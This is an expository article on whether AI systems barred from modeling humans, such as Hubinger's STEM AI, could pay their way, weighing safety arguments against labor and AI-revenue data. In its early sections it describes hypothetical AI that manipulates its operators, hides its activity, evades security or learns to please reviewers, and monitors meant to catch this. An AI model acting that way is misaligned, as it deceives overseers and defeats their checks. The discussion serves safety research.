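# Whether AI Barred from Modeling Humans Could Pay Its Way

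## What an AI barred from modeling humans is, and what would make it viable

An AI barred from modeling humans is a proposed advanced AI that would work on science and engineering without a *human model*, an internal representation of what people believe, want or will do. AI safety researchers have discussed the idea since at least 2019. It appeals to them mainly because an AI without human models should be worse at manipulating the people who run it.

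A *restricted system* is an AI barred from modeling humans. It would compete with *general assistants* such as ChatGPT or Claude, which companies sell for any task. General assistants do *technical work*, whose results people can judge by proof, measurement or experiment without reference to anyone's mind. They also do *human-facing work*, whose quality depends on understanding, persuading, advising or managing people. A restricted system would do only technical work, so its developer would give up the revenue from customer service, management, advice, persuasion and much writing.

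### Why avoid human models

The proposal to do without human models comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their proposal went against much of the research in their field, which had AI learn human preferences from what people say, choose or approve of, because those preferences are hard to write down. An AI that has learned to predict approval has a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their case as decisive, but they wanted more people to work on AI without human models.

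Their central worry was manipulation. An AI that has gone wrong, through a bug or a badly chosen goal, might hide its activity, get past security or mislead its operators, and a good psychological model of the operators makes all of this easier. They write that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". *HumanLLM* (2026), a paper on training language models to imitate human psychology, including biases and obedience to authority, warns that more faithful imitation brings a greater capacity for social engineering, though this is not a measured result. Human modeling can also cause trouble without a malfunction. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design a city's transit system. Reviewers try it on invented city data, and the plans look good. That is fair evidence that the plans are good if the AI has no human model, but an AI with one may have learned what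 reviewers like. They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that the score becomes a worse measure of the student's knowledge as it rises.

Avoiding human models also limits how people can oversee an AI. Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed this problem in a February 2021 conversation, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Trainers can reward an AI for its results alone, or they can also judge the steps by which it got there. Judging the steps guards against an AI that reaches right answers by reasoning nobody would endorse, but the judgments carry information about the people who make them into the AI. Shah guessed, using an admittedly made-up number, that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, while adding almost nothing to a sales AI, which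 is already full of it. A strictly restricted system would therefore learn only from results, and its reasoning might turn out very strange. Garrabrant accepted that risk but thought it different in kind from the risk posed by an AI that models people. With enough effort, monitors might learn to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people, but Garrabrant saw no hope of telling an AI that models people legitimately from one that models them to manipulate them. Shah had more faith in oversight and would not have put resources into the plan, but did favor steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

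### STEM AI and two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from those subjects. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a model's internal workings, to make sure that it is not thinking about anything outside this sandbox. Hubinger saw a gap even so: a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still create other models that look beyond it. And a STEM AI could not help with research on aligning AI with human wishes, since that research is about humans. Hubinger found this handicap in none of the other ten proposals. (STEM AI is easy to confuse with the "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*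 (2025), which would answer questions without pursuing goals. That design takes away agency, not subject matter.)

Hubinger scored every proposal on safety and on two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead, which roughly means that the AI costs about as much to train as its rivals. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished AI can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. A superb theorem prover that is cheap to train is competitive on training, but it is no use to a company that wants customer complaints answered. Hubinger named performance as a main obstacle for STEM AI, and Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded that modeling humans may be the best way to do well at many tasks.

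Neither term is about profit, because Hubinger's concern was whether safe AI could keep up with unsafe AI and replace it. A product can fail that test completely and still be profitable in a niche, or pass it and lose money if rivals copy its discoveries before its developer has charged for them.

### Three strengths of restriction

AI "for science only" may mean any of three things, and a developer gives up very different amounts for each.

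*Restriction by training data* is the strictest. The developer leaves data about people out of training, so the model can't learn about them from it. AlphaFold 3, presented in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), comes close. It takes the sequences of proteins and nucleic acids and the chemical formulas of smaller molecules, and predicts the position of every atom. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, and from some structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold. Its developers graded it by distance, without relying on anyone's opinion. On a test set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, a prediction counted as correct if the small molecule's atoms were, on average, within 2 ångströms of their measured positions.

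AlphaFold 3 is also narrow. In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) pointed out that most foundation models for science suit a single domain or type of data, and considered a scientific model able to reason across the natural sciences a promise not yet fulfilled. The AIs that work across the sciences today are language models, which learned from human writing. This raises the question of whether a developer could train a model on that writing while leaving out the parts about people.

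Evidence from other subjects is encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train language models with knowledge of biology but not medicine. A classifier marked the medical tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and the models learned nothing from them. The largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. On medical text, the best filter left a model no better than an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size. Filtering also takes little computation. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a similar project on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the machine-learning filter used under one percent of the computation that went into training.

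This may not carry over well to human minds. Medicine is a topic that a classifier can identify, but almost everything people write assumes a reader, including a physics textbook that heads off a common mistake or a code comment that warns the next programmer. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even puzzles contain information about whoever set them. A model may be able to learn about human minds from small traces like these. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents. A filter strict enough to remove all information about human minds might leave very little text to train on.

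*Restriction by testing* gives the developer more freedom in choosing data, but the finished model must pass a test for the absence of human models. Researchers can detect human models when they are present. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small language models stories about a character with a mistaken belief. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could recover what the character believed separately from what was true.

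Showing absence is much harder. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, handles stories of this kind, and compares them with two tasks that involve no minds. In one, a photograph no longer matches the scene it shows. In the other, a copied list in a Python program keeps its old value after the original changes. The researchers swapped the output of each attention head (a small component that moves information between parts of the text) from one prompt into another and recorded how far the answer moved. Largely the same heads influenced the answers in all three tasks. The pattern of effects across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Injecting a signal from the photograph task into the belief stories shifted the answers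 slightly more than injecting a signal from belief stories did.

This makes the test hard to design. An inspector who finds this machinery cannot conclude that a model represents minds, because a model that only ever handled code might need it too. A developer who removed it would risk damaging the model's ability to program. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model also has machinery used only for beliefs, which an inspector could look for, but nobody can yet say what a passing result would look like. Quizzing the model would not solve the problem, because a model can score badly and still model humans. GPT-4o plainly does model them, yet its accuracy fell to 9 percent on stories that earlier researchers had picked for difficulty.

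Failing the test would be expensive, because the developer might have to start again with different data. Rathi and Radford write that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard, and that a few steps of further training undo the effects of current "unlearning" methods. Hubinger's STEM AI proposal avoids some of this problem by combining technical training data with inspection.

*Restriction by sale* is the weakest form and barely counts as a restriction. The developer takes a general model, perhaps adds technical training and tools, and sells it for technical use. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a clear example. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented it in April as a purpose-built model for biology and drug discovery, available through ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products to organizations that pass a review. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*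 (2026) describes a later version that combines the coding and tool-using abilities of the general model GPT-5.5 with more skill in chemistry and genomics. On OpenAI's own tests, it scores modestly higher than GPT-5.5: 27.5 against 25.1 percent in medicinal chemistry, 21.6 against 20.4 percent in genomics, and 63.2 against 55.8 percent in help with laboratory protocols. The controls that OpenAI describes limit who may use the model, to reduce the risk of biological misuse. They do not limit what it can represent about people, and OpenAI grades it on communication, among other kinds of work.

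Most products that companies market as AI for science appear to be of this sort. They show that customers will pay for technical work, but they are not restricted systems and don't make anyone safer from manipulation.

### Three meanings of viable

A reader commenting on the published transcript of the Garrabrant and Shah conversation complained that it didn't discuss what incentive AI companies would have to use such methods, instead of whatever gives the best results soonest and at the lowest price. Shah answered that the two speakers hadn't brought up these incentives because both knew about them and probably agreed on their strength. That was reasonable for a debate about safety, but it left open whether any developer would build a restricted system voluntarily and how much the system could earn. If it earned too little, it would need some subsidy, mandate or agreement to survive beside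 general assistants, and the exchange didn't address which.

Whether a restricted system is viable depends on what "viable" means. Let *C* be the full cost of building and running the system, and *R* the revenue it brings in over its life.

- It *covers its own costs* if *R* is at least as large as *C*.
- It *attracts investment against general assistants* if its expected return, allowing for risk, is at least as good as the return on putting the same money into a general assistant.
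- It is *worth funding although it loses money* if *R* falls short of *C*, but the benefit to everyone other than the developer is larger than the difference. That difference, *C* − *R*, is the *funding gap*.

Covering costs, attracting investors and benefiting society are separate tests, as some invented figures show. Suppose a restricted system costs $10 billion and earns $12 billion. It covers its costs, but an investor who cares only about profit won't build it if the same $10 billion spent on a general assistant would earn $20 billion at similar risk. Now suppose the restricted system earns only $6 billion, but the medicines and materials it helps to invent are worth another $15 billion to patients, rival firms and the public. It fails as a business, but a government that covered the $4 billion loss would have made a good bargain.

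In that last case, if general assistants would have produced the same medicines anyway, the public has gained little from the restricted system except safety, and the safety alone has to be worth $4 billion. The argument for a subsidy therefore depends on what general assistants can do in science as well as on what restricted systems can.

Evidence has to come from neighboring businesses, such as companies that use AI to find drugs, sellers of engineering software, and AI developers with a science edition of a general model. Almost none of them is barred from modeling humans, so what they earn and spend is only indirect evidence about restricted systems. Their revenue probably overstates what a restricted system could earn. GPT-Rosalind, for example, searches the literature, takes instructions in ordinary English and discusses its results with scientists, which a system without human models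 might do badly or not at all. The price customers pay for GPT-Rosalind is therefore closer to an upper limit on what they would pay for a restricted rival than to an estimate of it. Businesses built on tools like AlphaFold are a closer match, because the tools contain little or nothing about people, but these businesses' accounts can only show what a narrow tool earns.

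## Four positions on whether such systems could be built and sold

There is little direct evidence on whether a restricted system could pay its way, so views rest mostly on argument. Some people expect such a system to fail in the market. Others think its technical work could be worth more than everything the restriction rules out. Advocates of "Tool AI" want rules and public money to support limited kinds of AI. A fourth position is that profit is unimportant, because one restricted system working on a few great problems would be enough. Most people who made these arguments were writing about safety, and some discussed money in only a sentence or two.

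### The market would reject them

Shah put this view most bluntly in 2019, two years before the conversation with Garrabrant. After writing a long reply to Kumar and Garrabrant's post, Shah summed it up in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research that Shah edited, by saying that an AI barred from having human models "will not be very useful, and people will use other techniques".

An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and its users want very few of them, so it needs information about which ones they want. Shah measured this information in bits. Each bit halves the number of behaviors still open, so ten bits narrow about a thousand possibilities to one, and twenty bits narrow about a million to one. On this account, the most useful AI is the one that takes in the most bits about what people want and interprets them correctly. But an AI that has done this understands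 people well, so it has a human model even if nobody set out to give it one. A developer who keeps the human model out must also keep out most of the bits, which limits how useful the AI can be. Shah illustrated this with the gap between Siri, which Shah took to run on hand-written rules, and Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded a good deal of this in their post. The transit system in their example is for human passengers, so even the statement of the problem involves people. Written specifications also tend to leave out things the customer cares about, which is one reason researchers want AI that can work out what a person meant. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how to automate that step without modeling humans. People would have to turn each vague wish into an exact task themselves, or use other systems that don't model humans to do it.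 They don't discuss what this would cost, but customers would be paying for engineers to write specifications as well as for the AI, while a general assistant would accept the vague wish as it was.

Hubinger came to a similar worry by asking what people want advanced AI for. Hubinger feared that an advanced AI limited to science and engineering might have far fewer uses than an unrestricted one. Hubinger had the same doubt about "microscope AI", a proposal in which people study a trained model to learn what it knows but never let it act. Microscope AI could still help a chief executive with a few large decisions to make, since the executive could learn from it and then decide. An AI limited to science and engineering could help with such decisions only where they depend on engineering, and many depend on staff, customers and competitors.

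Shah's argument is weakest for tasks that can be specified completely in writing. A program that predicts the shape of a protein needs almost no information about what people want, because its target is a set of measured positions. Shah allowed that tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but expected them to hit an upper limit on usefulness too. The prediction of market failure therefore depends on how much of what customers pay for is like protein prediction rather than the transit system.

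Shah thought AI without human models could be built, but that it would be hard to get anyone to settle for it. Shah saw only very strong global coordination, or a single developer so far ahead that it could accept worse performance, as ways around this. Advocates of Tool AI hope for something like that coordination, while the case for a single great project depends on something like that lead.

### Technical markets alone are rich enough

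Hubinger's view of performance on purely technical problems, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, was much more favorable. Work on these problems could yield economic gains that "could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI", and could help cure major illnesses. Hubinger thought a STEM AI might do perfectly well for anyone who wants advanced AI mainly for such gains.

An AI that answers customer complaints saves about what it would have cost to have staff answer them, one complaint at a time. A better battery or a new antibiotic has to be invented only once, and then everyone can use it. If a restricted system made even a few such inventions, the lost revenue from customer service might look small.

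Leaders of the big AI companies present scientific progress as a major benefit of AI. DeepMind, co-founded by Demis Hassabis, gives its mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", as quoted in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AI that could replace people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that scientific progress is the biggest driver of progress overall. Aguirre observes that people trying to build superintelligence often cite cures for every disease, the reversal of aging, and breakthroughs in energy and space travel.

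None of these executives endorses a ban on human models. All three have built their companies around general systems, which is some evidence against the view that technical work is enough. If most of the benefit lies in science, they may be building general systems because they think only a general intelligence can do the best science. DeepMind's mission puts the two in that order. Or they may need the income from human-facing work to pay for the science. Either reason would count against a restricted system. But they may also just want both kinds of revenue, in which case their choice is little evidence of whether technical work could support a company by itself.

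Hubinger's passage is about gains to the economy. He didn't claim that such an AI could pay its way, which depends on what its developer earns from sales. If a new catalyst saved the chemical industry $50 billion a year and its inventor collected $1 billion in license fees, the inventor might still be unable to pay for the AI that found it. Some people doubt even the claim about gains. Epoch AI, a research group, has argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work, not research.

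### They need public money or rules

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks companies left to themselves will keep building the wrong kind of AI. Aguirre says they want to capture a significant part of the world's economic output, about $100 trillion a year, by replacing human labor. A company selling tools to scientists could comfortably cover its costs and still struggle to attract investors, because replacing labor could earn far more.

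Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines three properties at or above the level of the best humans: *autonomy* (independence of action), *generality* (breadth of scope) and *intelligence* (competence at mental tasks). Aguirre considers this combination dangerous and argues that governments should prevent anyone from building it. *Tool AI* is all other AI. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but narrow. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is highly capable but does only one thing. Systems with two of the properties would be more useful and riskier than these, and would need careful management.

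The rules would include legal caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and strict liability for the most dangerous systems, with exemptions to encourage limited ones. In the essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre also calls for public institutions: AI that governments develop under democratic oversight, nonprofit developers modeled on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and a national program of AI for science run by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

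With those limits in place, Aguirre expects Tool AI to be "an enormous industry". Smaller models would still need huge quantities of specialized chips. Companies that could no longer compete by making models bigger would compete by making them better and more specialized, which might leave more room for startups than there is now. Science would continue too, since physicists, for example, need good instruments more than they need replacing. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer to arrive and considers this a real drawback, but thinks the delay is justified because people can always build AGI later if they learn to do it safely. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre was still arguing for purpose-built tools, with liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

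Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, puts more weight on safety standards. In Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he compares AI with biotechnology. He argues that nobody thinks a country must permit human cloning to have vaccines, because where the law sets safety standards, "companies will innovate and meet them and give you safe medicines." On this view, regulation creates demand for safe AI that developers then compete to satisfy, as a large customer would.

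Tegmark defended the idea in late 2025 in a podcast debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI (The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). Ball objected that a law against superintelligence has to define it, and that any definition would probably cover things people want. He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up many sciences and reasoned about law better than any lawyer, without threatening anyone. A ban might also give one officially approved group a monopoly on research. Tegmark answered that the law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing the harms society won't accept and requiring each developer to convince independent experts with no financial stake that its product is unlikely to cause them.

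Ball's objection would also apply to a law requiring AI to have no human models, since no accepted test exists for their absence. A standard like Tegmark's could avoid the problem by requiring developers to show that their AI can't manipulate people beyond some limit. That should be easier to show for a restricted system than for a general assistant, so the standard would favor restricted systems without mentioning human models.

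The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published a Tool AI scenario in 2025 as part of its AI Pathways project. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek, though the institute notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse the result. The scenario explores whether advanced AI with limited agency could deliver many of the benefits expected from AGI. Nearly all the experts preferred such a future, at least for the near term. When a reader pointed out that a ban on AI agents had won just one of 39 votes in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, an organizer replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave AGI possible later. That is a reasonable attitude toward safety, but it might worry an investor, because if the rules that protect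 a restricted system are likely to lapse in ten years, the developer has only that long to earn back the cost of training it.

A more basic difficulty in borrowing these arguments is that Tool AI is limited in autonomy, generality or intelligence, and none of those limits stops it from modeling humans. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, an account of a talk Tegmark gave in Lisbon in 2025, gives AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples of acceptable tools. AlphaFold would qualify as a restricted system, or nearly, but a self-driving car would not, because it has to predict whether a pedestrian at the curb is about to step into the road. Aguirre wants people to have AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first, which an assistant can hardly do without some idea of what its user wants. Aguirre also counts personalized persuasion and manipulation among the serious dangers that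 Tool AI would still pose.

A restricted system would therefore be safer than most Tool AI in the respect that concerned Kumar and Garrabrant, but its developers would have less to sell. Tegmark expects tools to help with tutoring, for instance, which depends on working out what a student has misunderstood. Even if Aguirre is right about an enormous industry, restricted systems could serve only part of it. The case for public support may then be stronger for restricted systems than for Tool AI generally, since they would have fewer customers. Some safety-minded AI development already relies on outside support. LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, started with donations.

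### Profit is the wrong test

One could also stop treating a restricted system as a product. Hubinger wanted safe AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and listed three ways it might do so. It could be an example for others to copy, help with research on aligning later AI, or give its owners a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning roughly a lead so great that rivals could no longer stop them. None of these requires a profit. A STEM AI is poorly suited to alignment research, but Hubinger thought the technology it produced might bring a decisive strategic advantage. Its owners could then use that advantage to invest heavily in aligning other, more competitive forms of AI.

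Under this plan, the system needs a sponsor and a short list of problems to solve, but it may never need customers. The sponsor could ignore customer service and advertising. The greater popularity of general assistants would not matter as long as the restricted system solved its problems first. The sponsor would also judge the funding gap differently, comparing the cost with the value of avoiding a disaster rather than with revenue.

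Hubinger also thought the plan might backfire, because a STEM AI would advance technology without improving anyone's understanding of alignment, and some of that technology would probably make other powerful AI easier to build. The owners might reduce this risk by having the AI work on technical problems that bear on alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), though Hubinger was unsure whether that was possible or would help. It is also an odd task for an AI barred from modeling humans, since an emulated brain is about as complete a human model as one could have.

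Shah doubted the plan for another reason. Even if a developer got far ahead and wanted to use its lead to stop others from building dangerous AI, its AI could not consider how governments or the public would react to any step, because that takes a human model. People would have to devise the strategy themselves, with the AI contributing only new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly hard to do, but admitted to having little more than intuition to support that judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant raised a milder form of the same problem. Even if an AI had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it would not be obvious how to get from there to a better future.

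The sponsor would also have to decide whether to share the results. A cure benefits the world most if everyone gets it, and the public case for funding a restricted system depends on counting those benefits. But a decisive advantage requires keeping at least some inventions from rivals. A government could try to do both by publishing the medicine and classifying the rest, but it could not count the same invention as both a benefit shared with the world and an advantage over rivals.

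### Where the positions conflict

Much of this disagreement is about quantities that somebody could measure, at least roughly. Shah's prediction holds only if human-facing work makes up most of what customers want from AI. If it is a small part, a restricted system loses little by not doing it.

Software makes that share hard to estimate. Most programs are for people, and a programmer has to guess what those people want, although programming looks like technical work because a computer can test whether code runs. Suppose, for illustration, that customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, with $50 billion going to plainly human-facing work, $40 billion to software and $10 billion to the rest of science and engineering. A restricted system would compete for half the market if it could write commercial software, but only a tenth if it couldn't.

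Current spending would be a poor guide, though, if Hubinger is right about the size of the gains from solving technical problems. The optimists' case depends on AI research being worth far more than the modest sums laboratories now pay for software tools, and on the developer keeping enough of that value. Economists call the extent to which inventors can keep the value of their inventions *appropriability*. Low appropriability weakens the commercial case but may strengthen the case for public money, since private investors tend to neglect inventions that mostly benefit other people.

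Competition from general models threatens nearly everyone's argument. If general assistants do science just as well, the developer of a restricted system can't charge much for its discoveries. A sponsor hoping for a decisive advantage wouldn't get one either, because rivals would be making the same discoveries at about the same time. Only those who would forbid or limit general assistants have an answer, and it depends on enforcement. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce caps on computation because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. Ball doubts that countries would cooperate on a ban. They would certainly be under pressure not to, because the more developers give up general assistants, the more money a developer that keeps selling them can make.

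## How much paid work and AI revenue depends on dealing with people

Shah expected customers to reject restricted systems because most of what they want from AI involves people. Two checks on this are wages, which show what employers already pay people to do, and AI companies' sales. Wages support Shah's view much better than AI sales do, mainly because programmers are a small part of the workforce but a large part of the market for AI.

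### Social skills in the labor market

Economists usually measure how much a job involves dealing with people using O\*NET, a survey-based database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It lists six social skills: coordination, instructing, negotiation, persuasion, service orientation and social perceptiveness. Analysts rate each skill in each occupation for importance, from 1 to 5, and for the level the job demands, from 0 to 7. The level scale includes examples for each skill. For persuasion, asking for donations to a charity is near the bottom, and changing a jury's mind in a complex case is near the top.

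The Harvard economist David Deming used these ratings in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017). He averaged each occupation's scores for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness, scored its use of mathematics separately, and sorted occupations into four groups by whether they were high or low on each measure. He then used census data to track each group's share of American workers. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that required a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the workforce. Jobs heavy in mathematics but less social, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew most in jobs that demanded both social and mathematical skills. Deming kept each occupation's scores fixed, so these changes come from people moving between occupations, not from occupations requiring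 more social interaction than before.

He also compared two long-running surveys of young Americans, one of people who started work in the 1980s and one of people who started in the 2000s. Social skills predicted wages and full-time employment much more strongly in the later group, even among people with similar scores on cognitive tests.

The trend has since become less clear. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found that employment in retail sales, which depends heavily on dealing with customers, had fallen by a quarter in a decade, while the share of Americans working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had risen by more than half since 2010. But that rise came mostly from software and other computer jobs, the technical field where it is least clear that a restricted system could compete.

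Deming's measure can also mislead when applied to AI. He attributes the value of social skills to teamwork. People specialize and trade tasks, and they lose less time doing so if they get on well. An AI that did the whole team's job would have nobody to trade with. An engineer, for example, may need tact to get a bridge design past three other departments, but not to design the bridge. To that extent, the ratings overstate how much work requires a model of humans. They understate it for solitary jobs such as writing novels, because a novelist may hardly negotiate with anyone but has to know what will move a reader.

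### An example with seven occupations

The share of the labor market that counts as human-facing depends heavily on the definition. The table covers seven large occupations, with rounded figures based on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey for May 2023. The wage bill is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. The narrow definition counts a job as human-facing only if it mainly involves managing people or selling to them. The broad definition counts any job that someone would do badly without a good idea of what other people want.

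| Occupation | Workers (millions) | Average pay | Wage bill | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | 3.5 | $129,000 | $450 billion | Human-facing | Human-facing |
| Registered nurses | 3.2 | $94,000 | $300 billion | Physical | Human-facing |
| Software developers | 1.7 | $138,000 | $230 billion | Technical | Human-facing |
| Retail salespeople | 3.7 | $37,000 | $135 billion | Human-facing | Human-facing |
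| Accountants and auditors | 1.4 | $91,000 | $130 billion | Technical | Human-facing |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 2.0 | $56,000 | $115 billion | Physical | Physical |
| Hand laborers and freight movers | 3.0 | $39,000 | $115 billion | Physical | Physical |

Under the narrow definition, human-facing jobs account for 40 percent of the $1,475 billion total, physical jobs for 36 percent and technical jobs for 24 percent. Counting nurses as human-facing, because they have to calm and question patients as well as treat them, raises the human-facing share to 60 percent. Adding developers, who have to guess what users want, and accountants, who advise clients, raises it to 84 percent and leaves no technical jobs. Including truck drivers, who have to predict what other people on the road will do, would raise it to 92 percent.

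These seven occupations are too few to represent the whole economy, and they overstate technical work's share because software and accounting are unusually large fields. The United States has about 4 million engineers, architects and scientists, including social scientists. They earn about $370 billion a year, a little under 4 percent of all wages. Computer and mathematical jobs add about 6 percent. The most natural customers for a restricted system therefore employ people who earn about a tenth of American wages.

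Judged by wages alone, Shah's premise looks right. But wages leave out the value of inventions, from which Hubinger expected the large gains, and employers may pay an AI for different work than they pay people for.

### What people ask AI to do

Consumers rarely ask AI for code. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. All seven researchers except Deming worked at OpenAI. Language models sorted the messages by topic, so no person had to read them. Nearly 80 percent of use was for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Only 4.2 percent of messages were about programming, less than half the share that asked for tutoring or teaching.

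Only part of this 80 percent is human-facing. Practical guidance mostly is, because the researchers define it as advice tailored to the user, such as a personal workout plan. Seeking information covers facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, and an AI can look those up without knowing anything about the person who asked. Writing is closer to guidance. About two-thirds of writing requests are for ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarize or criticize text that the user supplies, but even editing requires some sense of how a reader will take a sentence.

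The sample also leaves out ChatGPT's business, enterprise and education plans. By June 2025, 73 percent of consumer messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

Claude's users are more technical. The newest edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's regular study of them, covers the spring of 2026. In Claude's chat app and in Cowork, an agent for office work, about a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical output. About a third produced documents or other written work, and about another third produced explanations, guidance or other conversational answers. Those figures exclude Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Across Claude as a whole, computer and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30 percent of use, though computer and mathematical occupations account for only 4 percent of American jobs. Management accounts for 7 percent of jobs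 but 4 percent of sessions.

Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey, so they seem to be using Claude for things other than managing. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgment and awareness of context, and some mentioned building trust and managing people. If they are right about today's models, a restricted system currently loses less than the wage figures suggest, because general assistants aren't yet doing much of the human-facing work that employers pay for.

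### Why messages are a poor guide to money

Counting messages gives a student's free question the same weight as an engineer's instruction that starts an afternoon of automated programming. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison cites OpenAI's February figures of more than 900 million weekly users, of whom 50 million, or 5.6 percent, were paying consumer subscribers. Anthropic books the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

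Free use may still be worth a lot to users. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate, based on experiments on what people would pay, that generative AI gave American consumers at least $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. This benefits society but doesn't help a developer cover its costs.

Customers who do pay spend far more on some tasks than on others. Companies typically pay by the token, and the Economic Index found that a work conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Building the app therefore uses at least fifteen times as many tokens as giving the explanation. Programmers also tend to choose more expensive models. Opus served 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of conversations in chat and Cowork. At the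 prices in Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile of the company, a token from Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as one from the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Building the app with Opus would bring in at least thirty times as much revenue as giving the explanation with Sonnet, though each counts as one conversation.

Anthropic filed an S-1 with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, before a planned sale of shares. According to the filing, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The top 5 percent of Enterprise users who did use Claude Code spent about twenty times that, or close to $1,500. But as Amplifying's *Claude Code* points out, this compares the heaviest users of one product with the average user of the others. For a fairer comparison, Anthropic's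 documentation in April put the cost of Claude Code at $150 to $250 a month for each developer at a business customer, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic more than doubles its public estimate* (2026). On that basis, a developer brings in perhaps two to four times as much revenue as a colleague who doesn't code.

Most companies have many more of those colleagues than developers. A firm that spent $200 a month on AI for each of 100 developers and $70 for each of 900 other employees would spend $20,000 a month on the developers and $63,000 on everyone else. Low spending per person is therefore weak evidence that human-facing work is a small market. The number of those 900 who use AI at all matters more, and for now it may be small. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that talks to large corporate customers, found that engineering and data science departments accounted for most of their AI spending.

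Anthropic's S-1 separates usage fees from subscriptions, but it doesn't separate coding revenue from other revenue. By Sacra's account, the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of it from usage and 21 percent from subscriptions. Coding agents use many tokens, but usage fees also come from companies that build customer-service bots, legal assistants and other products on Claude, so the fees can't all be counted as coding revenue. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74 percent of revenue. A year earlier there were 950 customers of that size, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

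### How much AI revenue comes from coding

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

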